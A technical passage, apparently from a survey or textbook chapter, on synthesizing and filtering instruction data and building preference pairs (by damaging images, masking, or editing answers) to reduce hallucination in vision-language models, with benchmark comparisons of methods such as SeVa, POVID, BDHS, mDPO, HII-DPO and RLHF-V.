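Longer answers bring back the risk that LRV-Instruction was designed to reduce, since each added sentence may include a claim that the image doesn't support. The teacher's access to the image makes that risk more acceptable than it was for LLaVA, but also makes the filtering that follows more important.

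### Filtering the output

Developers usually filter with rules first, because rules take little compute to run. Liu, Lin and colleagues deleted answers of more than 30 words. They also deleted any text that mentioned a "given caption" or a "bounding box description", since these phrases show that the teacher model was working from text rather than from the image. They removed questions about facial expressions too, because Visual Genome's captions do not record them and GPT-4's answers could only have been guesses. STEP3-VL-10B's developers used rules to remove degenerate text, such as endless repetition, from the data for their 2026 model, which is described below.

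When preparing data for an earlier training stage, *LoopVL* deleted answers that exceeded the length limit instead of truncating them. Truncated answers would have taught the model to stop partway through.

The next step is deduplication, because large collections combine many public datasets, which often contain the same images and questions. *LoopVL* compared both image hashes, which are short codes computed from the image file, and standardized question text. Using both lets developers keep two different questions about the same photograph. Developers usually also remove overlap with test data at this stage.

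Rules and hashes cannot detect fluent answers that are wrong. Liu, Lin and colleagues had ten experts check 500 examples from LRV-Instruction. The experts judged that 91% of the instructions suited the image and 85% of the answers were acceptable. If the sample is representative, about 60,000 of the 400,000 answers were unacceptable.

Learned filters try to judge content. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Align2LLaVA*, trained one for questions and another for answers, on the reasoning that a good answer cannot rescue a pointless question. Their method works as follows:

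1. GPT-4V and text-only GPT-4 write alternative questions and answers for 960 images from LLaVA-Instruct.
2. Seven computer science students rank the alternatives, and other annotators review each ranking. Questions lose marks if a reader could answer them without the image or if they give away what it shows.
3. The researchers train two reward models on the rankings, one that scores a question given the image and one that scores an answer given the image and the question.
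4. CogVLM, an open VLM, writes one question and three answers for each of 158,000 COCO images.
5. The question model keeps the best 30% of the questions. The answer model then picks the best of the three answers to each and keeps the best 30% of those.
6. The language model inside the VLM rewrites the surviving examples in its own style. It then compares each new version with the original and keeps the original if the rewrite has changed the meaning or fits its style no better.

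Steps 4 and 5 leave 9% of the data, or about 14,000 examples. Detailed descriptions skip the question filter because their questions come from a fixed list. The answer model selects 9% of these descriptions directly.

A learned filter's failures can also be hard to notice. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* warns that a poorly calibrated filter may keep samples that are fluent but unsupported by the image. Huang and colleagues trained their filters on only 960 images, all from COCO, and expect that a new domain would need new human rankings.

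### Scale and composition in 2026

Current instruction sets are far larger than LLaVA-Instruct and contain much more than conversations about photographs. The Chinese company StepFun collected millions of prompts on mathematics, coding, science and logic from open sources for STEP3-VL-10B, a model with 10 billion parameters. It added open datasets for reading text, locating objects and understanding charts. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), a stronger internal model wrote the answers.

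StepFun divided the instruction tuning into two stages, followed by reinforcement learning. The first stage used nine text samples for every multimodal one and ran for about 190 billion tokens, to build reasoning in language. The second used equal numbers of text and multimodal samples and ran for about 36 billion tokens. Most of the instruction tuning therefore involved no images. The token totals include repeated text because some sources appeared more often than others.

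The OpenMOSS team trained MOSS-VL, a model for images and live video, without any reinforcement learning. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), the model's main instruction tuning used 7.6 million samples and 102.8 billion tokens. The data covers questions about single images, sets of images, videos and plain text, as well as document reading, captioning, mathematics and code. The team took some of the data from existing collections and synthesized some itself.

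A further 560,000 synthetic samples trained MOSS-VL to decide when to speak during a video. Each sample marks, after every frame, whether the model should stay silent, start a reply or finish one. Existing question-answer data could not teach this because they always place the answer right after the question. On a test of alerting the user at the right moment, the model scored 66.0, against 37.5 for the best open competitor.

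Smaller teams can start from open collections. *LoopVL* took 13 billion of its 16.81 billion instruction-tuning tokens from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's instruction set, which has 22 million samples. Another 3 billion came from a set about spatial relations, and 0.55 billion came from the 665,000-sample mixture that accompanied LLaVA-1.5 in 2023. Other large open collections are FineVision, with about 24 million samples, and Honey-Data, with about 15 million.

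Sample counts are a poor guide to the size of these datasets. The LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 set averages about 600 tokens per sample in *LoopVL*'s mixture, while MOSS-VL's samples average about 13,500. Long videos and documents probably explain much of the difference, and the two teams may also count image tokens differently.

### Quality and quantity

Liu, Li and colleagues compared mixtures of their three data types on 90 questions about COCO images. A score of 100 means that the model's answers were rated as highly as those of text-only GPT-4, which was given the captions and bounding boxes. The model scored 21.5 without instruction tuning, 73.8 with conversations alone and 85.1 with all the data. Adding 5% of the descriptions and 10% of the reasoning questions to the conversations, about 9,000 examples, raised the score from 73.8 to 80.5. These examples improved the score more than the remaining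 91,000 did. The test questions came from the same pipeline as the training data, and GPT-4 judged the answers, so the test favors models that write like GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues compared their 14,000 selected examples with a random sample of the same size. In every case they added the same captions and short questions from LLaVA-1.5's training data.

| Synthetic instructions used | LLaVA-Bench | MME perception | ScienceQA |
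|---|---|---|---|
| All 158,000 | 43.2 | 1,396.9 | 66.1 |
| Random 14,000 | 41.6 | 1,405.3 | 66.5 |
| Filtered 14,000 | 42.9 | 1,431.3 | 66.3 |
| Filtered and rewritten | 49.0 | 1,408.8 | 67.4 |
| Filtered, rewritten and reviewed | 50.2 | 1,448.0 | 66.8 |

The random sample worked almost as well as the full set, so most of the synthetic instructions were redundant for these tests. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 41.6 to 50.2, with 7.3 points coming from rewriting and review and only 1.3 from the filters trained on human preferences, although Huang and colleagues credit those preferences for the rise. The 1.3 points are within the noise, since Liu, Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.0 points when they ran the original LLaVA three times on this test.

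One plausible reason is that rewritten answers are closer to what the model would produce on its own, so less of the training goes into changing its style and more into content. Another is that GPT-4, which judges LLaVA-Bench, gives higher scores to the rewritten style. The much smaller changes on ScienceQA, where style matters little, are compatible with both explanations.

The final model, trained on the smaller set, scored lower than the full-data model on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people (45.6 against 47.1), and on the general test MMBench (61.1 against 62.2). Training time fell only modestly, from 7 hours to 5.5, because the captions and short questions remained.

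*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a larger controlled comparison. The baseline was about 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, an open instruction collection. The company removed duplicates, filtered and rebalanced the examples, and added synthetic data. It then trained models on the original and curated versions, using the same architecture, recipe and number of tokens (25 billion). The paper calls this stage pre-training, although the data are instructions. With a language model of about 2 billion parameters, the curated version raised the average score on 20 public tests by 11.7 points.

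That average depends heavily on the skill of locating objects. Based on the reported figures, four tests of this skill account for nearly three-fifths of the total gain. On the seven other tests whose formats had guided the curation, the average rose by 4.8 points, from 68.8 to 73.6. On nine tests that had not guided it, the average rose by 7.2 points, which is better evidence of a general improvement. The study shows that the choice of data within a fixed token budget matters a great deal. It does not separate the effect of better examples from that of new ones, because the added synthetic data included tasks chosen to strengthen particular skills.

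### What imitation leaves out

Every answer in these datasets is treated as correct during training. For the beach photograph discussed earlier, training on "The women are playing soccer" makes "volleyball" less likely at that point in the sentence, because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to 1. But the model trains only on text that the teacher wrote. If the model's own answers tend to drift into describing a volleyball net, training cannot correct them at that point, because the teacher's answer contains no such description.

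Negative instructions, which teach a model to reject false claims in a question, help only in part. GPT-4 chose the false claims without knowing which mistakes the student model makes. The gain on POPE's adversarial questions is small, as one would expect if the instructions underrepresented the errors the student is most likely to make.

The student also learns the teacher's style and its errors, such as those in the 15% of sampled LRV-Instruction answers that the experts did not accept. Huang and colleagues argue that forcing a language model to adopt another model's writing style can degrade its existing strengths, so they added the rewriting step.

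A correct answer can teach a student model to guess if the answer depends on details that only the teacher model can see. Liu, Li and colleagues noted that reading the brand on a yogurt pot requires a high-resolution image. If the teacher reads the label correctly but the student's image encoder blurs it, the student can lower its loss only by learning which brands are common. A filter that checks answers against the full image would approve this example, so developers can find such cases only by testing the student.

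## Making preference pairs by damaging the image

Preference pairs can include the student's own mistakes without an annotator or a stronger model. Each pair couples the student's answer about an image with its answer about a damaged copy, which is rejected. When the picture is unclear, the student relies on what usually appears in similar text, and its answer often contains the kind of error it also makes on undamaged images.

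For the beach photograph, the model might answer "soccer" when the picture is clear and "volleyball" when noise hides the ball. DPO uses both answers with the original photograph, so training makes "volleyball" less likely when the ball is visible.

### How much damage to do

For their version, SeVa, Zhu and colleagues took 16,000 image-question pairs from TextVQA and OCRVQA, two datasets about reading text in photographs and on book covers, and ignored the datasets' answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the same answer for the original and damaged images about half the time. Removing those cases left about 8,000 preference pairs, and DPO training on them took 0.7 hours on eight A800 processors.

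The researchers compared six kinds of damage:

| Damage to the image | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.5 | 85.9 |
| Random flip | 33.7 | 86.7 |
| Random crop, resized | 33.8 | 86.8 |
| Automatically chosen distortions (AutoAugment) | 35.0 | 86.5 |
| Mixture of standard distortions (MoCo) | 37.0 | 86.6 |
| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 | 86.7 |
| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 | 86.6 |

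Diffusion noise blends random speckle into the image in small steps, so the number of steps sets the amount of damage. In a separate test, MM-Vet scores peaked somewhere between 500 and 800 steps.

A medium amount of damage probably works best because weak and strong damage both produce useless pairs. After weak damage, the model often gives an equally good answer in slightly different words. The pair still passes the filter, but the choice of which answer to label as preferred is arbitrary. After strong damage, the answer may have little to do with the picture. The model already assigns such an answer a low probability given the original image, so the pair soon stops affecting the DPO updates. Medium damage produces plausible but wrong answers, which Zhu and colleagues call hard negatives.

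*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) shows this progression for a single word. The photograph contains a knife and a plate, and the model must continue a sentence that has just mentioned the knife. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely than the correct "plate", since knives and forks often appear together in text. With heavy noise, "pixel" becomes more likely than either, because the model starts to describe the noise.

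The right amount of damage also depends on the image's content. A flip leaves almost every statement about a photograph of a dog true, but it reverses the title on a book cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reversed text is why flips helped at all on their text-heavy images.

The exact ranking of the six methods is less certain than the table suggests. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the gap between weak and strong noise is about six answers. The researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, instead of changing all its weights. Halving the adapters' rank, which sets their size, lowered the best MM-Vet score from 37.2 to 35.5, a change as large as many of the gaps in the table.

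### What the simple method improved

SeVa did better on MM-Vet than further instruction tuning. Training on 102,000 labeled examples from the same two datasets raised the score only to 32.5, and training on 132,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's full instruction mixture raised it to 33.9. But LLaVA-1.5 had already been trained on all of these examples, so a second pass over them is a weak baseline. On POPE, training on the 102,000 labeled examples matched SeVa's score of 86.7.

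The 7B model's score on GQA, which tests short answers to questions about objects and their positions, fell from 62.0 to 60.7. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between following the format of traditional question-answering tests and doing well on newer, open-ended ones. The trained model also wrote longer answers on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, so some of its gains there may come from the GPT-4 judge giving higher scores for added detail.

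One of their examples shows how a more detailed answer can mislead. Asked to introduce a film from a still, the original 13B model described two men in suits. The trained model identified the film as *Casablanca* and said Sidney Greenstreet played Victor Laszlo. The researchers present this answer as accurate, but Paul Henreid played Laszlo.

### Adding misleading prompts

Most of SeVa's questions have short answers. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, developed a related method for long descriptions, called STIC. The first stage uses 6,000 unlabeled COCO photographs and builds each pair as follows:

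1. The model describes the photograph in response to a detailed prompt about its subjects, setting, mood and colors. This description becomes the chosen answer.
2. Half the time, the model also receives a misleading prompt, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene." Otherwise it receives a plain prompt and a copy of the photograph with altered colors or lower resolution. Its output becomes the rejected answer.
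3. The training example attaches both answers to the original photograph and a plain prompt, such as "Explain what is depicted in the photograph."

The last step teaches the model to write a careful description without the detailed prompt. The loss adds a small term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, which can fall under DPO alone.

The second stage reuses 5,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data, inserting the model's own description of the image before each question and fine-tuning the model on the original answer. At test time, the model can likewise describe the image before it answers.

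LLaVA-1.6-7B's average over seven tests rose from 54.7 to 58.7 after about six hours of training on four processors. Describing the image first contributed 1.1 points of this gain. Before training, describing images first had lowered the model's score from 54.8 to 52.5, so training had made its descriptions more useful to it.

Deng and colleagues also trained a version on the chosen answers alone. It averaged 2.5 points lower than the full method over three tests, which indicates that the rejected answers matter. The experiment removed the misleading prompts and the damaged images together, so it does not show how much the damaged images contributed. Doubling the number of photographs to 12,000 raised the gain on LLaVA-Bench from 1.9 to 3.1 points, but this difference is smaller than the variation Liu, Li and colleagues saw between repeated runs of that test. None of the seven tests measures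 hallucination specifically.

STIC still depends partly on a stronger model, since GPT-4 proposed the prompts. Some of the pairs in Deng and colleagues' published examples are also weak. When the program changed the colors in a photograph of a skier, the model described a purple jacket and a purple sky, which is correct for the altered picture and not an error the model would make with the original. When the program lowered the resolution of a birthday photograph, the rejected answer described a child looking at a cake and mentioned a blurred background. Almost everything in that answer is also true of the original, so the model can learn little from the pair except to write more and leave out remarks about blur.

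### From noisy pixels to masked attention

Two separately written answers usually differ in many ways besides the error. Zhou and colleagues try to keep everything else the same. Their method, POVID, combines rejected answers that GPT-4V wrote by corrupting correct ones with a second set that the model produces from noisy images during training. For an image $I$ after $k$ steps of noise, the model receives

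$$I_k = \sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\, I + \sqrt{1-\bar{\xi}_k}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar{\xi}_k$ shrinks towards 0 as $k$ grows, so the noise gradually replaces the picture. At each position in the correct answer, the model sees the noisy image and the correct words so far. Its most likely next token goes into the rejected answer. The two answers therefore match except where the noise changes a prediction. Producing the rejected answers during training also keeps them up to date with the model's current errors.

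The noise component alone lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 66.8% to 50.4%. The model's POPE score fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.2, although Zhou and colleagues write that image distortion helped on every benchmark. Adding the noise component to the GPT-4V corruptions lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 39.6% to 31.8%.

Amirloo and colleagues found a flaw in the token-by-token construction. If the correct answer contains "a parking meter", a model given a noisy image may predict "fire" instead of "parking", as in "fire hydrant". For the next position, the model is given the correct word "parking" and predicts "meter", so the rejected answer says "fire meter". The model would almost never write this phrase, so learning to avoid it is of little use.

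They also found that no single noise level suited every image, and that answers to noisy images tended to mention blur. Their alternative, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), leaves the picture intact and hides most of its tokens from the language model:

1. Take a reference answer from existing instruction data as the chosen answer, and split it into sentences.
2. Mask the image. Each image token stays visible with a probability of only 1%, and the model cannot attend to the others.
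3. Cut each sentence at a random point, keep its beginning and let the model write the rest. The context for each sentence is the reference text up to that point, so errors do not build up from one sentence to the next.
4. Join the completed sentences to form the rejected answer.
5. Convert both answers into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and compute their cosine similarity. If it is above 0.97, the answers mean almost the same thing, so try again with a new mask and new cuts.
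6. After five attempts, let the model write a complete answer without following the reference.

When a reference answer begins with yes or no, the program also swaps that word half the time, because the model could otherwise guess the rest without the image. Masking 99% of the image tokens works well on LLaVA-1.6, probably because many of them repeat the same information. For the MMPR dataset, the model finishes an answer without any image.

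Amirloo and colleagues describe BDHS as needing no external model, although the similarity check does use a small one. They compared it with POVID's noise component on LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same 5,000 images, questions and chosen answers each time:

| Source of the rejected answers | POPE | MMHalBench-Vision | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
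| GPT-4V corruption | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4V corruption and POVID's noise | 88.3 | 2.64 | 80.2 | 41.3 | 69.4 |
| BDHS with noisy images | 88.6 | 2.48 | 84.5 | 41.4 | 75.2 |
| BDHS with masking | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 43.4 | 75.6 |
| BDHS with masking, during training | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 43.1 | 74.1 |

Adding POVID's noise to the GPT-4V corruptions made four of the five scores worse, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' own experiments on LLaVA-1.5. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the nonsensical answers caused the worse scores. Within BDHS, masking scored better than noise on every measure.

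BDHS with masking made descriptions much more complete than the untrained model's, as measured by object recall. BDHS replaced GPT-4V well for helpfulness and coverage, but it improved the score on MMHalBench-Vision, which tests for hallucination, only when the model produced the rejected answers during training.

### Keeping the answer and changing the image

The methods so far compare two answers to one image, so the model can still learn text-only shortcuts, such as a preference for longer answers. *mDPO* (2024) adds a comparison in which the question $q$ and the chosen answer $y_w$ stay the same and only the image differs. If $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ one that fits the answer less well, the added loss is

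$$L_{\mathrm{image}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(m_w,q,y_w) - \rho(m_l,q,y_w)]\big)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the log-ratio from ordinary DPO. A general preference for longer answers raises both log-ratios by about the same amount. The difference stays near 0 and the loss near 0.69, where it started. To lower it, the model has to make the answer's probability depend more on the image.

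*mDPO* combines this loss with the ordinary DPO loss and an anchor, a term that penalizes drops in the probability of the chosen answer. *CHiP* (2025) also trains on visual preferences, and combines them with text preferences at the level of the whole response, its segments and its individual tokens.

The weakness of this approach is that changing the image rarely makes every detail of a long answer wrong. For example, the chosen answer might say that women are playing soccer on a sandy beach under a blue sky, and the second image might be a crop without the ball. The crop still shows the sand and sky, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole description given the crop, including the parts that are still true.

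Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HII-DPO* that this makes models overcautious and weakens knowledge they rely on for other tasks. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 52.7% to 30.7%, but accuracy on TextVQA fell from 58.2% to 47.3%. Re-Align, which also compares images, caused a similar drop. These results are for complete methods, so other parts of the training may have contributed to the drops in accuracy.

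### Removing one object

Yang and colleagues remove a particular object from an image, rather than damaging it at random with crops or noise, and check whether the model still mentions the object. An object detector called GroundingDINO finds, for example, the sink in a kitchen photograph. A program masks the sink and repeats the search until the detector no longer finds one. The target model then describes the altered picture ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention a sink, the picture goes into the training set, because it reliably triggers the model's tendency to name what belongs in a kitchen.

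In each HII-DPO pair, both answers describe the altered picture and begin with the same text, then diverge at one sentence. The rejected sentence names an object that the detector cannot find, while the chosen sentence mentions only objects it can find. This avoids penalizing true statements.

Starting from 8,000 Visual Genome photographs, Yang and colleagues reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained invented objects from 52.7% to 4.0% on Object HalBench, and its hallucination rate on AMBER from 35.5% to 13.5%. Its MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 33.8. However, in the same comparison, SENTINEL, the earlier method from which they took the idea of sentence-level pairs, achieved most of the reduction in hallucination without removing objects, reaching 5.5% on Object HalBench and 14.6% on AMBER.

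The altered pictures made more difference on a new test of about 800 images with masked objects. The untrained model mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions, the SENTINEL model in 38.8% and the HII-DPO model in 18.8%. The test photographs were not in the training data, but the same procedure produced the test and training images, which favors HII-DPO. The main results omit AMBER's coverage score, so they do not show whether HII-DPO achieved its low error rates partly by describing less.

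Yang and colleagues then used their images as mDPO does, pairing one fixed answer with the original and masked photographs. Adding these pairs to SENTINEL's training data lowered the error rate from 5.5% to 1.5% on Object HalBench and from 14.6% to 6.7% on AMBER. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.0% on VQAv2, a general question-answering test, and from 58.2% to 57.5% on TextVQA. Masking one object seems to do much less harm than the cruder image changes in earlier methods, but the researchers say the model still tends to give shorter, less detailed answers.

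Quality depends heavily on the detector. When the program masked each object only once, parts of it sometimes remained visible, and the final error rate on Object HalBench was 9.2% instead of 4.0%. Changing the detector's confidence threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 raised the error rate to 9.3%.

### Merging answers from several views

Damaged images can also help produce the chosen answer. *SHAPE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that different distortions draw the model's attention to different details. The model answers the same question about three copies of an image, one with changed contrast, one with weak noise and one with changed brightness. It then merges the three answers into one comprehensive answer, which becomes the chosen one, while its ordinary answer to the original image becomes the rejected one. The process can run for several rounds, each starting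 with the model from the previous round.

SHAPE thus rejects the same answer that SeVa would choose. Using similar data, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score to 41.8 (42.8 in another table in the paper), compared with SeVa's 37.2. Both approaches can work because the same answer may be better than one based on a damaged image and worse than a summary of several answers. But both lead to longer answers. Chen and colleagues report that their 7B model's answers average 57 tokens, more than those of the competing models, and they regard the extra length as a sign of better understanding. If MM-Vet's GPT-4 judge gives longer answers higher scores, that could account for part of both gains.

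The same group reused the idea in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called TITA. The merged and ordinary answers train a small reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the main VLM stays unchanged. As the VLM writes, the reward model adjusts the probability of each next token $y_t$:

$$\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_\theta(y_t)\,\pi_r(y_t)^{\lambda}$$

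Here $\pi_\theta$ is the VLM, $\pi_r$ the reward model and $\lambda$ the strength of the adjustment, which works best at 0.6. If the VLM gives "volleyball" 60% and "soccer" 40%, and the reward model gives them 30% and 70%, the adjusted probability of "soccer" is about 53%, which is enough to change the answer.

Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, and answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 1.4 seconds instead of 1.2. The share of that model's captions with an invented object fell from 37.1% to 10.5%, and MM-Vet rose from 61.8 to 65.0. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, pairs based on a single distortion raised MM-Vet by about 3 points, while the best merged version raised it by 8.6.

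To check the merged answers, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare them with the originals. GPT-4o chose the merged answer for 97% of the TextVQA questions and 85% of the OCRVQA questions. This doesn't show that the merged answers were more often correct, which could have been checked directly because both datasets include correct answers. The papers describe a merging step that uses the candidate answers but not the image, so a detail invented in the answer for one view can end up in the final answer.

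The POPE scores in these two papers also need some caution. TITA's reported score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 96.1. Given the share of wrong labels that Neuhaus and Hein found, a model that answered every POPE question truthfully would score only about 94, so better vision alone cannot explain TITA's score. The researchers may have run the test differently, since their Qwen model scores 91.3 before TITA training, compared with 86.3 in Zou and colleagues' tests. Another possible explanation is that the model reproduces some of the labeling errors.

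### When the chosen answer is wrong

Simple rules, such as searching for "blurry" or "pixelated", can catch some bad rejected answers. A wrong chosen answer is harder to detect because it usually reads well. If SeVa's model misreads a book title in the clear image and misreads it differently in the noisy one, training favors one wrong title over the other. Zhou and colleagues warn that pairs with two wrong answers may keep a model from learning to connect the image with the correct answer.

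POVID and BDHS take their chosen answers from LLaVA-Instruct instead of from the model itself. But some of those answers contain details that GPT-4 invented, such as the backpack beside the SUV's left rear wheel. If the model leaves out the backpack when it completes the answer from a masked image, the pair teaches it to prefer the answer with the invented detail. HII-DPO checks its chosen sentences with a detector, but the detector only confirms that objects are present, so those sentences can still describe the wrong color, action or position.

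Some of these errors are easy to prevent. SeVa's images and questions come from datasets with known answers, but Zhu and colleagues ignored those answers to show that the method works without labels. A developer with such answers can discard every pair whose chosen answer is wrong. For images without labels, a person can check a few hundred chosen answers to estimate the error rate before training.

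## Making preference pairs by rewriting the answer

Damaging an image gives developers little control over which errors the rejected answer contains. They have more control if they edit the answer itself, either by correcting a flawed answer or by inserting errors into a good one.

POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues that also uses noisy images, makes preference pairs by adding errors to correct captions. In one example, the photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the original caption says that one man is rowing. GPT-4V rewrote it so that the men have fishing poles and one of them is fishing. If the model in training had written the fishing version, a person could have made the same pair by removing the poles to correct it.

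| Direction | Starting text | Edit | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The model's own caption, with fishing poles | A person or a stronger model removes the poles | The edited caption | The model's caption |
| Corruption | A good caption, without fishing poles | A stronger model adds the poles | The original caption | The edited caption |

Whether a rewrite corrects errors or inserts them matters even when the resulting texts are identical, because only correction uses mistakes the model made. Inserted errors are another model's guesses at what it might get wrong.

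### Why small differences help

In DPO, the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\rho(x,y) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Both answers have the same tokens in the same context up to the first edit, so the terms for those tokens cancel when the loss subtracts one answer's log-ratio from the other's. At the edit, the terms differ, and training raises the probability of the right word relative to the wrong one. The answers may match again after the edit, but the terms for the matching tokens cancel only approximately because the words before them differ.

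Hugging Face's *IC VCO Dataset* includes a pair of captions for a framed portrait, one with "golden frame" where the other has "blue frame". The model can't reduce the loss on this pair by writing more formally or more briefly.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between two answers into three parts: the behavior people prefer, superficial features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. A model that learns the superficial features can score well without behaving better, and random variation increases the number of examples it needs. Making the pair through small edits to one answer removes most of these two unwanted kinds of difference.

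They also argue that correcting an answer is easier than ranking two. Annotators often disagree when two long descriptions each have strengths and errors. Even a clear ranking may not show the right answer, such as the exact time on a clock in the picture.

### Correcting the model's answers

For RLHF-V, people corrected 1,400 answers from Muffin, a VLM built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 changed segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

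The researchers changed the DPO loss to emphasize the corrected segments. If $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the set of changed ones, the log-probability of an answer becomes

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

with $\gamma$ set to 5. If 10 of an answer's 60 tokens have changed, they are a sixth of the text but carry half of the total weight.

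Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. People checked the answers to 146 questions and found that the share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative drop of 26%. The paper's headline figure of 34.8% refers only to hallucinated objects.

Half of the overall drop came from fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a human-labeled question-answering dataset, before preference training. This step alone lowered the rate to 65.1%. It did not reduce object errors, so the drop in those errors came from the corrections.

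The evidence for the extra weight is weak. With ordinary DPO, the overall rate was 57.5%, a difference of about three answers, and the model made fewer errors about numbers. The evidence for using corrections instead of rankings is stronger. A model trained on 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. But the two datasets also had different questions and answers, so the form of the feedback may not explain the whole advantage.

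The RLHF-V project later offered about 5,700 human corrections, according to SourcePulse's *RLHF-V* summary. The project's notes on Hugging Face's *RLHF V SFT* page say MiniCPM-V 2.0, a VLM designed to run on users' own devices, was trained with RLHF-V data.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, replaced the annotators with GPT-4. Their method, HA-DPO, works as follows:

1. The model in training describes an image from Visual Genome in detail.
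2. GPT-4 receives the description and the image's human-written region captions, but not the image. It labels each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and rewrites the hallucinated ones.
3. GPT-4 rephrases both the original and the corrected description three times, so that both are in its own style.
4. GPT-4 also turns the descriptions into questions with a right and a wrong answer.

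From 2,000 images, this produced about 6,000 pairs of descriptions and 10,000 pairs of short answers.

The region captions omit some of what an image shows, so GPT-4 can delete true statements. In a published example, a model described skiers under a blue sky with trees behind them. GPT-4 marked the sky and trees as hallucinations because no caption mentioned them. It also rejected the statement that snow covered the slope, although it had just accepted a sentence about people skiing down a snowy slope. The corrected description leaves out the sky and trees, so the pair trains the model to describe less of the scene.

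Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of error in their hallucination test, which used GPT-4 as a judge. On about 250 sentences, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time with the Visual Genome annotations alone, and 96% after people added missing facts. They describe adding facts only for the test, so the training data probably contain more mistakes.

HA-DPO modestly reduced the share of sentences in long descriptions that contained a hallucination, from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM. Before HA-DPO, MiniGPT-4 answered yes to 99% of POPE's random questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 51% to 86%, mostly because it stopped answering yes to nearly every question.

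### Adding errors to good answers

Developers can corrupt the answers in any dataset that already has good ones, without needing answers from the model being trained. For POVID, GPT-4V added errors to 17,000 answers from LLaVA-Instruct. In captions, it added objects that often appear with those in the image, changed the relationships between objects or gave them wrong attributes. In reasoning tasks, it altered the argument, sometimes without changing the final answer. In one answer, a person standing by a lake at sunset became a man on a field of ice.

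Training on these pairs alone cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an invented object by about two-fifths, more than using the noisy images alone did. The model's POPE score barely changed, from 85.9 to 86.0.

The boat caption suggests why training on some of these pairs helps little. In GPT-4V's version, one man is fishing, the other is rowing, and both are watching television, which a VLM would rarely write. The poles also appear in three separate places, so the edit could have been smaller.

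Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, tried to get more natural errors from other photographs:

1. A strong VLM answers a question about the image. This is the chosen answer.
2. GPT-4o mini masks the parts of the answer that name objects, attributes or relationships.
3. A search finds the most similar images in the training set.
4. A VLM fills in the masked parts, using one of the similar images instead of the original.
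5. If the completed answer's embedding has a cosine similarity to the chosen answer below 0.95, it becomes the rejected answer. Otherwise the program tries the next image.

(The paper's algorithm listing reverses the condition in step 5, which would keep the completions closest to the chosen answer.)

For the beach photograph, the masked answer would be "The women are playing __", and a similar photograph might supply "volleyball". The wrong word fits the sentence because it describes a real, similar scene. However, the filter checks only whether the two answers differ in meaning, so the completed answer may still be correct. For example, if the women in both photographs wear hats and the chosen answer mentions only their sunglasses, the completed answer may mention the hats.

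Xing and colleagues built pairs from 11,000 images. Their loss adds an image comparison like mDPO's to ordinary DPO, with the similar image as the worse match. The added comparison seems to account for most of the benefit:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.14 | 85.10 | 66.02 | 31.6 |
| Re-Align pairs, ordinary DPO | 88.18 | 85.23 | 66.26 | 30.9 |
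| Re-Align pairs, with image comparison | 88.65 | 85.16 | 68.10 | 32.1 |

On POPE's 3,000 random questions, the text pairs alone add one correct answer. The researchers also report a slight improvement on TextVQA, from 58.2 to 58.6, but Yang and colleagues found a sharp drop after Re-Align training when they tested HII-DPO.

### When the edit leaves a trace

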